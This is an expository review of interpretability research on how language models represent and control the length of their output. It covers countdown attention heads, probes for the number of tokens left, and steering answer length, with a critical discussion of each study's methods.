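In Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning alone accounts for 17 of the 27 points gained. Training on examples of the right length made every model worse. The reward probably helps because it depends directly on where the model stops. The counting task is less like writing, since the model sees the whole text at once and has to convert its count into a number, which it often fails to do even when the count is right.

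### A missing count or an unused one

Probes can read elapsed length in tokens within a few layers, which rules out the simplest form of the explanation that models miss limits because they don't represent how much they have written. Another possible explanation is that this representation has too little influence on when they stop. *How Much is Left?* reports that models' activations also carry information about how much is left, even when nobody has set a limit.

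A weaker version of the first explanation is still plausible. The model may keep a count that is too imprecise for long texts, or one in a form that it can't compare with the limit. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had three models write 1,000 summaries of government reports and then estimate how many tokens each contained. The errors were larger for longer summaries. Of the two Qwen3 models, the one that estimated length more accurately also kept to limits more closely.

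The strongest evidence for this version comes from giving models the count they seem to lack. As the model wrote, Xiao and colleagues inserted the number of tokens, words or sentences used so far after each sentence. The table shows the average error on the government reports.

| Model and unit | Without the count | With the count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, words | 60.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, tokens | 52.0 | 22.8 |
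| Llama-3.1-8B, words | 32.8 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | 108.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, words | 70.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, tokens | 58.2 | 61.3 |

In five of the six cases, including the count in the text at least halved the error, without any training. Some error was unavoidable, because a summary that ends with a complete sentence can rarely hit an exact number of words. The improvement shows that these models can act on a count when they have it in usable form. But Qwen3-4B did no better with a token count, so having the number isn't always enough.

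In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to estimate at each token how much of the answer remains, and used its estimates to influence the choice of the next token. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score for exact lengths from 30.9 to 64.8 on a version of LIFEBench with limits in tokens.

Llama-3.1-8B is much worse at obeying limits in tokens than limits in words, though one might expect the opposite if it simply tracked tokens. GPT-4o also did worse with tokens, missing those limits by 74 per cent on average, compared with 31 per cent for words in the original LIFEBench. This doesn't prove that either model counts words. People often ask for 300 words and hardly ever for 300 tokens, so models may have learned how long a 300-word text usually is without learning the same for tokens.

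Models' reports of their own length are poor evidence for either explanation, because a model with an accurate count could still report a different number. In LIFEBench, models were asked to add a word count to their answers. They tended to exceed short limits but report fewer words than they had written, and to fall short of long limits but report more. Both errors bring the reported number closer to the requested one. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number regardless of how much it had written.

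The success of reinforcement learning favours the second explanation, since rewarding the right length helped the model meet length limits without any practice in counting. But the training could also have made the count more accurate. Repeating the reinforcement learning with the early layers frozen could show which happened, because elapsed length first appears in those layers. If scores rose as much as before, the original count must have been good enough, and the model must have learned to use it better.

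Neither explanation accounts for the largest failures. Miscounting alone doesn't explain why a model writes 1,000 words when asked for 8,192. Zhang and colleagues gave the 8,192-word requests to four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The models' answers averaged between 567 and 1,090 words, and some included refusals. The researchers suspect that the pre-training data contain too few long texts.

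When Zhang and colleagues gave four models a detailed outline, similar to a table of contents, for each creative-writing task, GPT-4o mini's score at 8,192 words rose from 1.7 to 71.9 and DeepSeek-V3's from 6.1 to 76.4. The models were therefore capable of writing that much. They may not have needed to count the words, because following an outline with enough sections produces a long text even if the model only keeps track of which section comes next.

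## Counting down to a known target length

When a user asks for a ten-word sentence, the model has the target length before it writes the first word. It still has to compare its progress with that target as it writes so that it can prepare the ending in time. For example, if the sentence must end in "telescope", the ninth word has to be one that "telescope" can follow.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, by Jacob Dunefsky of Yale University and Wes Gurnee and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, examines this task in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. A typical prompt is 'Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word "telescope".' For targets below 11 words, almost all of the model's sentences had exactly the requested length. Errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error was still under four words at a target of 24. Because the prompt fixes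 the last word, the researchers can use the score the model gives that word to measure how ready it is to end the sentence.

### Where the model looks up the target

In the prompt, the token "-word" follows the number 10. The vector at "10" can't encode whether the request is for a ten-word sentence or a ten-minute speech, because the model hasn't processed the unit yet. The vector at "-word" is the first that can contain the complete target.

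To find out when the model uses this vector, Dunefsky and colleagues patched it. They took pairs of prompts with the same final word but different target lengths. Suppose the model answers a request for six words with "The astronomer looked through the telescope", and a request for ten with "The astronomer looked through the old notes beside the telescope". (These sentences are made up.) The experiment then has four steps:

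1. Cut off the longer answer after the five words that both answers share.
2. Take the model's activations at "-word" in the six-word prompt.
3. Put them in place of the activations at "-word" in the ten-word prompt, at one layer.
4. Record the score of "telescope" as the next word, then repeat the procedure for every other layer.

If the patched activations carry the target that the model uses, the score should rise, because the sixth word should now be the last.

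Patching raised the score sharply between about layer 4 and layer 18. After layer 18, the score dropped almost to its level without patching. Patching at one layer can only affect what later components take from the token, so the model must have moved the target length to "-word" by about layer 4 and made little use of it there after layer 18. The vector may still contain the number in later layers, and a probe might well find it, but changing it there has little effect on the sentence.

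The researchers rescaled the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, so the results show at which layers patching works best, but not how often the model would have written "telescope". The patches also always replaced a longer target with a shorter one. A useful control would patch in a target of eight words at the same point in the example. Three words would then remain, so the score of "telescope" should stay low. If it rose anyway, the patch might be conveying only that the sentence should be shorter.

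The experiment also leaves out cases where the target length shapes the sentence from the start, because the two answers had to begin with the same words. A model asked for 24 words might open with a long subordinate clause that it would not use in a six-word sentence. The patching results concern only the decision to finish, which is one part of planning a sentence.

### Three countdown heads

If the model stops using the target at "-word" after layer 18, attention heads in that layer are probably the last to read it. The layer has 64 heads. For each one, Dunefsky and colleagues measured the size of the vector that the head copies from "-word" to every token of the sentence. Only three heads copied a noticeable amount:

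| Head in layer 18 | When its output is large |
|---|---|
| 28 | Early in the sentence, then fades |
| 24 | From about the middle |
| 30 | At the very end |

The combined output of the three heads grows smoothly through the sentence and peaks just before the target length, whether the sentence is short or long, so the researchers call them countdown heads. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide the distance to the end of a line in a similar way, and also usually come in sets of about three.

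The measurements plot the output against the fraction of the sentence completed rather than the number of words remaining. At the halfway point, three words remain in a six-word sentence and 12 in a 24-word sentence. A head that tracked the fraction would peak at the same place on this scale for every target length. Plotting the output against the number of words remaining would show whether the head tracks that number or the fraction. An error of 5 per cent in the fraction is about a third of a word in a six-word sentence but more than a word in a 24-word sentence, so a model that relied on the fraction would make larger errors in longer sentences. The model's errors do grow with the target length, although an imprecise count of words would also have this effect.

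The argument that these heads control the ending relies on elimination. The target at "-word" stops mattering after layer 18, and only three heads in that layer copy much from the token. This is reasonable, but a head with a large output doesn't necessarily have a large influence. A small vector that points in the right direction can affect a prediction more than a large one that later layers don't use. The obvious test is to remove the three heads and see whether the model's sentences still end on time, but the study reports no such ablation.

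### Targets that the model infers

A text can also imply a length without stating it. If a document lists several codes of 20 characters each, the next code will probably have 20 as well. Dunefsky and colleagues studied this with random base64 strings, which are made of letters, digits and a few symbols. These strings have no grammar or meaning to indicate where they will end, so the model has to rely on length.

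Each prompt contained two strings of the same length between backticks, followed by a third. The researchers replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings were shorter. They then looked for the first point in the third string where a closing backtick was the most likely next token. The original strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters and the shorter ones had 10 to 24. They ran five trials for each of the 45 combinations, or 225 in total.

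After patching, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the length of the shorter strings, and it was nearly as accurate as when it processed the shorter-string prompt without intervention. For example, if the first two strings had 40 characters and the patched activations came from strings of 15, the model typically predicted that the third string would end after about 15.

The first two strings were unchanged, so the model could still have attended to all 40 characters of each. It evidently relied on the length recorded at the closing backtick instead of measuring the strings again. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly stores the width of a line at the newline that ends it. In both cases, the closing token is the first point where the model can determine the full length.

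This experiment is in one way more convincing than the one on sentences, because the predicted end followed the replacement length from 10 to 24 characters. A patch that merely disturbed the model might make it predict an early end, but it would not produce that pattern. However, all the replacements again shortened the target. The patch also changed everything at the closing backticks, so the experiment doesn't show which heads read the length there.

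### Comparing stated and inferred lengths

To connect the inferred lengths with the countdown heads, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the heads' keys, the vectors for earlier tokens that each head compares with its query. In this model, each group of eight heads shares one set of keys, and the three countdown heads belong to the same group. The researchers collected these shared keys from three kinds of text with varying lengths:

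- at "-word" in requests for a sentence of a given number of words
- at the closing backtick of base64 strings
- at the closing mark of DNA sequences.

They then calculated the cosine similarity between keys from different kinds of text. For each length in one kind, similarity rose to a single peak at some length in the other and then fell. The best-matching length increased roughly linearly with the original length, with an r² between 0.93 and 0.97 for the different pairs of text kinds. They interpret the slope of the fitted line as a conversion rate between units.

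If the heads work in tokens, we can predict the rate. Suppose a word averages 1.3 tokens and a random string has one token for every two characters. A word would then correspond to 2.6 characters, and the key for a ten-word sentence should look most like the key for a 26-character string. The real numbers of tokens per unit depend on the tokenizer but are easy to measure. Comparing them with the slopes would test whether the common unit is the token.

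An r² in this range is weaker evidence for a fixed conversion rate than it may seem, because many curved relationships would also give it. Over a range starting at zero, a straight line would fit with an r² of 0.96 if one length grew with the square root of the other, and 0.94 if it grew with the square. The keys for stated and inferred lengths clearly follow the same order, but it is less certain whether ten extra characters always correspond to the same number of extra words.

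The comparison is also observational. The patching experiments moved activations between prompts of the same kind, but moving them between tasks would test the shared representation directly. If the key for a 26-character string matches the key for ten words, then patching the activations from the string's closing backtick into the position of "-word" should make the model write a sentence of about ten words. The test could fail even if the representation is shared, because the activations also carry information about backticks and base64, but success would be hard to explain without a common code for length.

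### Matching the position to the target

A countdown also needs the current position, which the head gets from its query. Dunefsky and colleagues examined the keys at the end of the second string and the queries at every position in the third, using base64 strings of 5 to 49 characters.

In a plot of the first three principal components, the keys for different target lengths lie along a curve, and the queries for different positions lie along a similar one. The two curves line up so that, for heads 24 and 30, the key for a 30-character target is closest in direction to the query at approximately character 30. For head 28, queries from earlier positions match the keys for longer targets, which fits its early peak in sentences. The similarities also show ringing.

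It is odd that heads 24 and 30 have nearly the same alignment, although one becomes active from the middle of a sentence and the other mainly at the end. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers subtracted the average query and the average key before comparing them. If q̄ and k̄ are these averages, and δq and δk are the deviations for a particular position and target, the full inner product is

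q · k = q̄·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·k̄ + δq·δk

The similarity plot reflects only the last term. The third term depends on the position but not the target, so it can increase a head's attention early or late in any string. Two heads with the same match between position and target could still peak at different times. The difference could also come from the change of task, since the output measurements used sentences and the key and query measurements used random strings.

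Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that this is the same geometry as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaking. The two are similar, but ringing is common in such curves, so two unrelated counters could both show it. Alignment is stronger evidence because it concerns how a head compares two quantities. However, any head that attends most when position equals target needs queries and keys that match at that point, so different models could arrive at this solution independently if their tasks are similar.

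The two models may also get their position information from different sources. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues traced the character count to attention heads that combine the lengths of tokens. The Llama study doesn't trace how the position reaches the queries. In a random string, the number of tokens would be roughly proportional to the number of characters, so the model could produce the same curve by counting tokens instead of adding up characters.

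### Searching a corpus for other uses

So far the evidence comes from prompts that the researchers designed. To find other uses of the countdown heads, Dunefsky and colleagues made a set of probes from the sentence task and applied them to ordinary text. For a given distance d from the end of a sentence, the probe is

p_d = (average activation at distance d) − (average activation at all other positions)

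The activations are the output of the attention heads in layer 18. The inner product of p_d with the output at a new token is large if that output resembles what these heads produce d words before the end of a sentence.

The researchers ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and on 5,000 conversations from a chat dataset. They kept passages in which a probe gave a value of at least 1 at some token, a threshold they chose by rule of thumb. They had Claude Opus 4.6 summarise and label these passages, then selected by hand the ones they found interesting.

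| Text | What sets the length | Words from the end in the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet quoted in a news article | Twitter's character limit, according to the researchers | 2 |
| DNA sequence | Earlier sequences of the same length | 2 |
| SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code | The prefix "sha256" | 2 |
| Haiku | The 5-7-5 pattern of syllables | 2 |
| Cell in a plain-text table | The cells of the previous row | 2 |
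| Series of coin tosses | The number announced in the answer | 1 |
| Rounded number | The requested number of digits | 1 |

The DNA example shows how useful the method can be. It came from a search through ordinary text and suggested a hypothesis, and the researchers then used patching on repeated strings to test a version of it. In the coin-toss example, the user didn't ask for a particular number of tosses, so the target appears only in the answer itself. This is similar to a model announcing five reasons and then having to write five, although Llama was only reading an answer that another model had written.

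The tweet example is less convincing. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that the model recognises a tweet and counts down to the 280-character limit, but a countdown from 280 would be little help in predicting where most tweets end. According to Twitter figures reported in The Jakarta Post's *typical tweet shorter since character length doubled* (2018), only about 1 per cent of tweets reached 280 characters, 12 per cent had more than 140, and the typical English tweet had 33.

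The limit may matter more for some tweets. *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2020) found that tweets of around 140 characters became less common as soon as Twitter raised the limit from 140 to 280 in November 2017, so many people had evidently been writing up to the old limit. The Pile dates from 2020, so it can contain tweets from both periods. But a completed thought, a hashtag or a link can also signal the end of a tweet. Comparing the probe's response at the end of short and long tweets would show whether the limit affects it. If the response is just as strong after 33 characters as at the end of a long tweet, the model isn't counting down to 140 or 280.

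The probe's response to the haiku doesn't look like a simple countdown either. The probe responds to most tokens of the poem, most strongly to the newline after the second line, and negatively to the newline after the first. Dunefsky and colleagues think the negative value may arise because they built the probe from positions two words before the end. But if the heads tracked the syllables left in each line, the response should build up towards the end of all three lines. The pattern could instead reflect how close the whole poem is to its end.

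In the rounded-number example, someone asked for the area of a circle, rounded to 15 digits of pi, and the model that answered took this to mean that the area should have about 15 digits. According to Dunefsky and colleagues, Llama tracks how many three-digit tokens remain. Fifteen digits make five such tokens, so this is a short countdown with a clear target, much like the sentence task.

The probes add some uncertainty. They use the whole attention output of layer 18, so any of its 64 heads could cause a high value. They also pick up whatever else distinguishes the end of the training sentences. For example, the word before "telescope" is often "the" or "a", so a probe for that position could partly respond to articles. The hashes, DNA sequences and table cells contain no articles or grammar, so the results on them make it more likely that the probes respond to an approaching end.

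Hand-picked examples also can't show how often this happens. Suppose 500 passages exceed the threshold and 50 of them involve a countdown. One could easily choose seven examples from those 50, but the other 450 would suggest that the heads mainly do something else. Labelling a random sample of the passages, without knowing which had high or low values, would give a less biased estimate.

### One mechanism or several similar ones

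The study's title claims a shared mechanism. One version of this claim is that the same three heads serve many tasks in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The evidence is fairly good for sentences and repeated strings, where the heads' keys represent both kinds of target in a similar order. For hashes, haikus and the other examples from the corpus, the only evidence is high probe values. No one has shown that the model needs these heads for any of the tasks.

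A probe can predict remaining length well on one task without having found a general countdown. *How Much is Left?* trained linear probes on the activations of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models as the models counted from 0 to a number given in the prompt, or from that number down to 0. The probes predicted the number of remaining tokens well within each task, but on ordinary answers they did no better than a constant guess in any of 22 combinations of training and test data.

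In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on counting down did worse than a constant guess when the model counted up, with an average error of 184 tokens compared with 118. This is probably because the number just written in a countdown shows how many numbers are left, so the probe could rely on that number. When the model counts up, the number rises as the remaining length falls. Success at one counting task is therefore little evidence that a probe has found something general. No probes were run on the larger Llama model, so these results don't rule out a shared countdown there.

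The other version of the claim is that different models use the same mechanism. The comparison here is between Claude 3.5 Haiku breaking lines and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct ending random strings, so both the model and the task differ. A closer comparison would run Llama on text wrapped at a fixed width and check whether its countdown heads respond near the end of each line. Such text is common in training data but is not among the examples selected from the corpus. The researchers chose those examples by hand, so its absence is weak evidence either way.

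The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku is also more complete than the evidence for Llama. Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's newline predictions by altering its estimate of the characters remaining. The Llama study altered the target length but not the countdown that the heads produce from it. A test of the countdown would replace the heads' output seven words before the end of a sentence with their usual output one word before the end. If the model relies on the countdown, it should then try to finish the sentence immediately.

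Wes Gurnee and Emmanuel Ameisen worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. They knew which geometry to look for and used similar methods. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the countdown heads. Sinii and Balagansky worked independently on open models, but they didn't examine heads that compare a position with a target.

A recent attempt to reproduce another finding about Claude is a reason for caution. Anthropic researchers had reported that the model chooses a rhyme word before it begins the line that ends with it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested three of their claims in open models and reproduced only one, with a qualification. Changing the activations at the newline before the line had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 composed lines. The change almost always determined the next token, but its effect had disappeared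 six words later. The open models were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the original, so they may lack an ability that larger models have. Alternatively, the models may store a plan in a form that the tools could not detect.

Countdown heads should be easier to check than rhyme planning, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has public weights and the study names the heads. Another team could remove heads 24, 28 and 30 in layer 18 and measure how well the model ends ten-word sentences, base64 strings, table cells and wrapped lines. If one mechanism handles all four tasks, performance should fall on all of them, and by much more than after removing three other heads from the same layer. If performance falls only on the sentences, the other tasks must rely on different heads.

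## How many tokens are left in an answer of no fixed length

The countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct start from a length that the prompt states or implies. A question such as "Why are oceans important?" does neither. Let T be the position of the end-of-text token, counted from the start of the answer, and t the position of the token the model has just written. The remaining token count is

r_t = T − t

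and it reaches zero at the end-of-text token.

In an open answer, T depends on tokens the model hasn't chosen yet, so any estimate of r_t is a forecast of the model's own behaviour. *Fuel Gauge* (2026), a study that predicts how long multimodal models will reason, treats length as the first arrival of a terminating token. If p_i is the probability that the model stops at token i, given that it has not stopped earlier, then

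P(T = n) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_{n−1}) · p_n

Each p_i depends on the tokens sampled before it, so nobody can compute the expected length without sampling actual answers.

A good forecast of the number of tokens left can stay the same while the true number falls. Suppose a model had a 1 per cent chance of stopping at every token, whatever it had written. The expected number of tokens left would be 100 at the start and still 100 after 500 tokens. Real answers are more predictable, because a model that has just written "so the total is" probably has little left to write.

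### Three predictors and a four-token answer

*How Much is Left?* tests how well a linear probe can read r_t in three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Two of its seven datasets consist of counting up or down. The other five contain school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts) and trivia (TriviaQA). The tests cover 20 combinations of model and dataset, every one except Mistral on TriviaQA. The per-token probe makes a new estimate at every token of the answer. The paper compares it with a constant (the median remaining count of the test answers) and with a countdown from a probe's estimate at the end of the prompt.

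They illustrate the scoring with a made-up answer of four tokens to the question "How old is the son?"

| Token | True count | Constant | Countdown | Per-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Average error | | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The countdown falls at the right rate but starts five tokens too high, so it stays five too high throughout. The per-token probe is off by 2, 0, 2 and 0 tokens. Its estimate wrongly rises from 3 to 4 at the third token, but because it makes a new estimate at each token, it can also correct a bad start.

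### What the prompt already reveals

At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's error on the natural-language datasets was 0.57 to 0.88 times the constant's. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error was 42.3 tokens and the constant's was 58.7.

No predictor that reads only the prompt could eliminate this error, because the models choose tokens partly at random. When the researchers had Llama answer every GSM8K test question ten times, answers to the same question differed from their typical length by an average of 30 to 35 tokens, depending on the method of calculation. The probe therefore achieves 57 to 69 per cent of the improvement that a predictor reading only the prompt could make over the constant.

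About half of the probe's improvement doesn't require the model's activations. A regression on only the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5 tokens. Earlier work on scheduling predicted answer lengths with a separate small model that read the prompt. Anyone who reads "What is the capital of Peru?" expects a short answer, and a model that represents the question will also represent much of what makes the answer short.

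In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already predicted answer lengths from the activations at the prompt, using small neural networks instead of linear probes. Their predictions correlated well with the actual lengths in instruction-tuned models and less well in base models. The correlation remained strong when they trained the networks on one collection of prompts and tested them on another, though the predictions became less accurate.

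Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of an answer in tokens before writing it. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. They interpret the gap as a lack of self-awareness. Asking for the length in tokens may be part of the problem, since models also follow token limits much less well than word limits.

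### What the answer adds

The next table gives the average error over all tokens of Llama's answers.

| Dataset | Constant | Countdown | Per-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

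The per-token probe beat the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them, including all six with Mistral. The probe and the countdown were within a token of each other in two, and the countdown won by more than a token in the other five.

The later activations could still add information even though the probe does worse than the countdown, because the countdown is given the exact position t and the probe must recover it from the activations. A predictor given both the countdown and the activations would be a clearer test.

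When the per-token probe does better, its extra information most likely comes from the text the model has already written. Once the model has worked through a problem and begun to state the result, any reader could tell that the answer is nearly finished. The researchers compared their probe with surface features of the prompt, but not with a predictor based on the text of the unfinished answer, so it is unclear how much of the probe's advantage comes from information that isn't visible in the text.

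*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's activations predict the correctness of its answer better than the visible text does. In answers that had not stated a result within the first 48 tokens, a probe on the activations scored an AUC of 0.758, while a simple word-based classifier that read the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 0.641. But a fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the word-based classifier did, and across questions the activations did not beat every text-only predictor. The same could easily be true of remaining length, which is probably easier to predict from text than correctness is.

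A control with shuffled labels shows that the per-token probe isn't just fitting noise. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on Llama's GSM8K answers with the remaining-token counts shuffled. The error was 66.5 tokens when counts were shuffled across answers and 67.6 when they were shuffled only within each answer, compared with 34.5 for the probe trained on correct counts in the same run.

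The shuffle within answers also shows that knowing an answer's length helps little without knowing the current position. In an answer of 200 tokens, the remaining count falls from 199 to 0, and the best single guess, about 100, is off by 50 on average. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore comes from tracking progress through the answer.

The estimate develops later in the network than a count of elapsed tokens, which other researchers could read from the second layer. In Qwen3-4B, the error in reading r_t was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third and then levelled off. This makes sense if the estimate depends on what the question requires and how much of the solution is complete, which the early layers have not yet computed.

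All of these results exclude answers that had not ended after 1,024 tokens. For Llama, this removed at most 0.5 per cent of answers for GSM8K, but 14 to 16 per cent for MATH and 31 to 37.5 per cent for OpenThoughts. Excluding unfinished answers is reasonable because their r_t is unknown, but they are also the longest answers, for which forecasts might be least accurate. The results therefore don't show whether the activations can be used to predict that an answer will continue for thousands of tokens.

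### Earlier predictions, made for scheduling

Companies that run language models want to know r_t because handling short requests first reduces users' average wait. To do this, a server has to predict which requests are short.

Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025), in *When Will the Tokens End?*, predicted the number of tokens left, T − t, at every token. They used activations from layers 8 to 15 of three models answering 1,000 prompts. Their main predictor is a graph network, a small neural network that treats each layer as a node and learns how to combine the layers. The lowest average errors were 9.5 tokens for Gemma-7B, 13.6 for Mistral-7B and 24.9 for Llama-3-8B.

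These errors look much smaller than those in *How Much is Left?*, but most of Llama's answers here had no more than 150 tokens. If every answer had 100 tokens, always guessing 50 tokens left would be wrong by only 25 on average. The real lengths vary, so a constant guess would do worse, but Piotrowski and colleagues don't report how much worse.

Their relative errors also look implausible. For Gemma, they report an average error of 9.5 tokens but an average relative error of only 0.48 per cent. Both figures could be correct only if the model sometimes had about 2,000 tokens left to write. The absolute errors are therefore safer to rely on.

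In *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, Xie et al. predict length by giving more weight to the activations at tokens where the model is uncertain, and report an error 29 per cent below that of the best earlier method. They also update the estimate at each token as the model writes. *TokenCast* (2026) extends forecasting from single answers to the tokens AI agents use during a task. An accurate forecast helps a scheduler even if the model doesn't use it.

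### Probes that do not transfer well

If the activations contained one general estimate of remaining length, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. In *How Much is Left?*, probes only sometimes did. Those trained on natural language beat the constant prediction in 29 of 44 tests on a different dataset, including 10 of the 18 tests on counting tasks. Probes trained on counting tasks never beat it on natural language.

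The researchers suggest that the counting tasks are too easy because the length of the answer depends on a single number in the prompt. A probe can succeed with any direction that follows that number, even one unrelated to length in other tasks. Varied questions force the probe to find a more general direction.

The natural-language probes were also limited, because they transferred poorly to other datasets. Llama's GSM8K probe beat the constant on only one of four other datasets, MMLU-Pro, with an error of 164 tokens compared with 172. The probe trained on OpenThoughts, which has much longer answers, did worse than the constant on GSM8K, where its error was 108 tokens compared with 70.

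This test is strict because the constant is the median of the answers used for testing. A probe could rank every position correctly and still do worse than the constant because all its estimates were 80 tokens too high. Refitting only each probe's scale and offset on the new dataset would show whether the probe has this kind of bias or its direction doesn't track length at all. If the probes then beat the constant, the case for a general estimate would be considerably stronger.

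### The jump at "Wait"

A model that reasons in text sometimes states a result, writes "Wait" and starts again. A forecast of the remaining tokens should rise at this point because there is more to write, whereas a countdown would keep falling.

The researchers tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, since the larger models rarely retract their answers on such easy problems. In one example, the estimate was about 7 tokens as the model wrote that someone was 25 years old. It rose to 71 just before "Wait" and 277 at "Wait". About 800 tokens remained, so the estimate moved in the right direction but was still far too low.

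"Wait" occurred 55 times in 1,287 answers. At those points, the probe's estimate of the number of tokens left rose by 72.8 on average, and it rose in 95 per cent of cases. It fell by 0.7 on average at comparison tokens from other answers, matched for position and for the probe's overall accuracy. No other token had as large an average effect as "Wait".

The jump may mean that the model's activations encode the extra work ahead. But the researchers point out that the probe might have learned a weight for "Wait" itself, because the word usually comes long before the end of an answer. The comparison tokens can't rule this out because they were different words, though matched in other respects. The probe also reads every layer, including the token embeddings, which makes the current word easy to identify.

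In the example, the estimate stayed between 194 and 271 for the next six tokens. A weight on the embedding of "Wait" would not explain that by itself, although attention heads could carry information about the word forward. The size of the jump could help distinguish the explanations. If the activations encode how much work is ahead, the estimate should rise more before a long reconsideration than before a short one. A weight on the word would produce about the same rise each time.

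The researchers would like to detect "decorative" reasoning, in which a model appears to reconsider but does not. They propose that a "Wait" without a rise in the estimate of remaining tokens may be a sign of it. That sign would be unreliable if the probe mainly detects the word "Wait", which is one reason to find out whether it does.

### Progress through a chain of thought

Other researchers have tried to read how far a reasoning model has got through its thinking, as a fraction of the whole. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, trained linear probes for the relative position p = t/T in the thinking of two DeepSeek-R1 models. One can convert this into a remaining count:

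r = t · (1 − p)/p

At token 300, a progress of 0.6 means that 200 tokens remain. If the probe gives 0.5 instead, the estimate rises to 300 remaining tokens, so a modest error in the fraction causes a large error in the count.

The estimated progress usually rises steadily, but in one example it dropped when the model began solving the problem again by another method. On average, "wait", "hmm" and "again" lowered it, while "right", "so" and "okay" raised it. This agrees with the jump at "Wait" in Qwen3-4B, but in both cases it is unclear whether the probe responds to the words themselves or to what they signal.

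The fraction of a text already written is hard to read precisely. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided reasoning texts into ten equal parts and trained probes to identify the current part. The best probe for each of three models was right 30 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On texts of more than 16,000 tokens, which were left out of training, the best accuracies were only 14 to 25 per cent.

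Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their probes may partly read the token position and the expected length. The drop on long texts fits this. No text in the training set is longer than 16,000 tokens, so token 10,000 is usually near the end of a training text, but it may be only halfway through a longer one.

*ROM* (2026) shows how to check for such shortcuts. It trained a probe to tell the last 20 useful tokens of a solution from the first 20 redundant ones, with 85.9 per cent accuracy. A classifier given only the position did no better than chance, and one given only the words and word pairs reached 63.4 per cent. After the researchers removed what the words could explain, the probe still reached 84.6 per cent. The same check on the jump at "Wait" would show how much of that jump depends on the word itself.

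The number of tokens left differs from the amount of work left because a model can keep generating redundant tokens after it reaches the correct answer. In *DyCon* (2026), a language model judged where the correct answer first appeared in other models' reasoning. The median position was 33 per cent of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. To predict the number of tokens left, r_t, accurately, a probe must therefore predict how long the model will go on checking a result it already has.

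### Steering the length

To see whether the direction found by the probe affects length, the researchers of *How Much is Left?* added it to Llama's residual stream while the model answered 1,319 GSM8K questions. If w is the part of the probe's weight vector that belongs to the chosen layer, they changed the activation at every token to

h′ = h + α · w/‖w‖

A positive α raises the probe's estimate and should lengthen the answer, while a negative one should shorten it. The table shows the average answer length in tokens.

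| Layer | α = −8 | α = −4 | α = 0 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 |
| 16 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

At layer 24, answer length changed in the expected direction at every step, ranging from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. At layer 8, a small positive change made answers shorter instead of longer. At layer 16, the same change made two thirds of the answers run to the 1,024-token limit. The researchers chose to emphasise layer 24 and this range of α after seeing the results for all three layers.

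They checked the quality of the steered text by measuring how probable it was under the original model, but did not measure whether the answers were still correct. This check can miss repetition, a common kind of damage, because repetitive text is easy to predict. An answer that repeats itself until the limit may score well even though it is useless. The runaway answers at layer 16 did score well. This is less of a concern at layer 24, where at most 2.1 per cent of answers reached the limit.

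The study also has no control with random directions. Many changes to the residual stream might change answer length, so without this control we can't tell how much the probe's direction differs from a random one in its effect. At layer 24, one sign of the direction shortens answers and the other lengthens them, which is some evidence that the intervention doesn't merely damage the model.

Directions unrelated to a remaining count can have a similar effect, though. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) lengthened and shortened a model's reasoning with a direction taken from a single pair of long and short thoughts. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a direction taken from the contrast between fast and slow thinking. A shift towards a more hesitant style would make an answer longer even if the model had no estimate of the answer's length.

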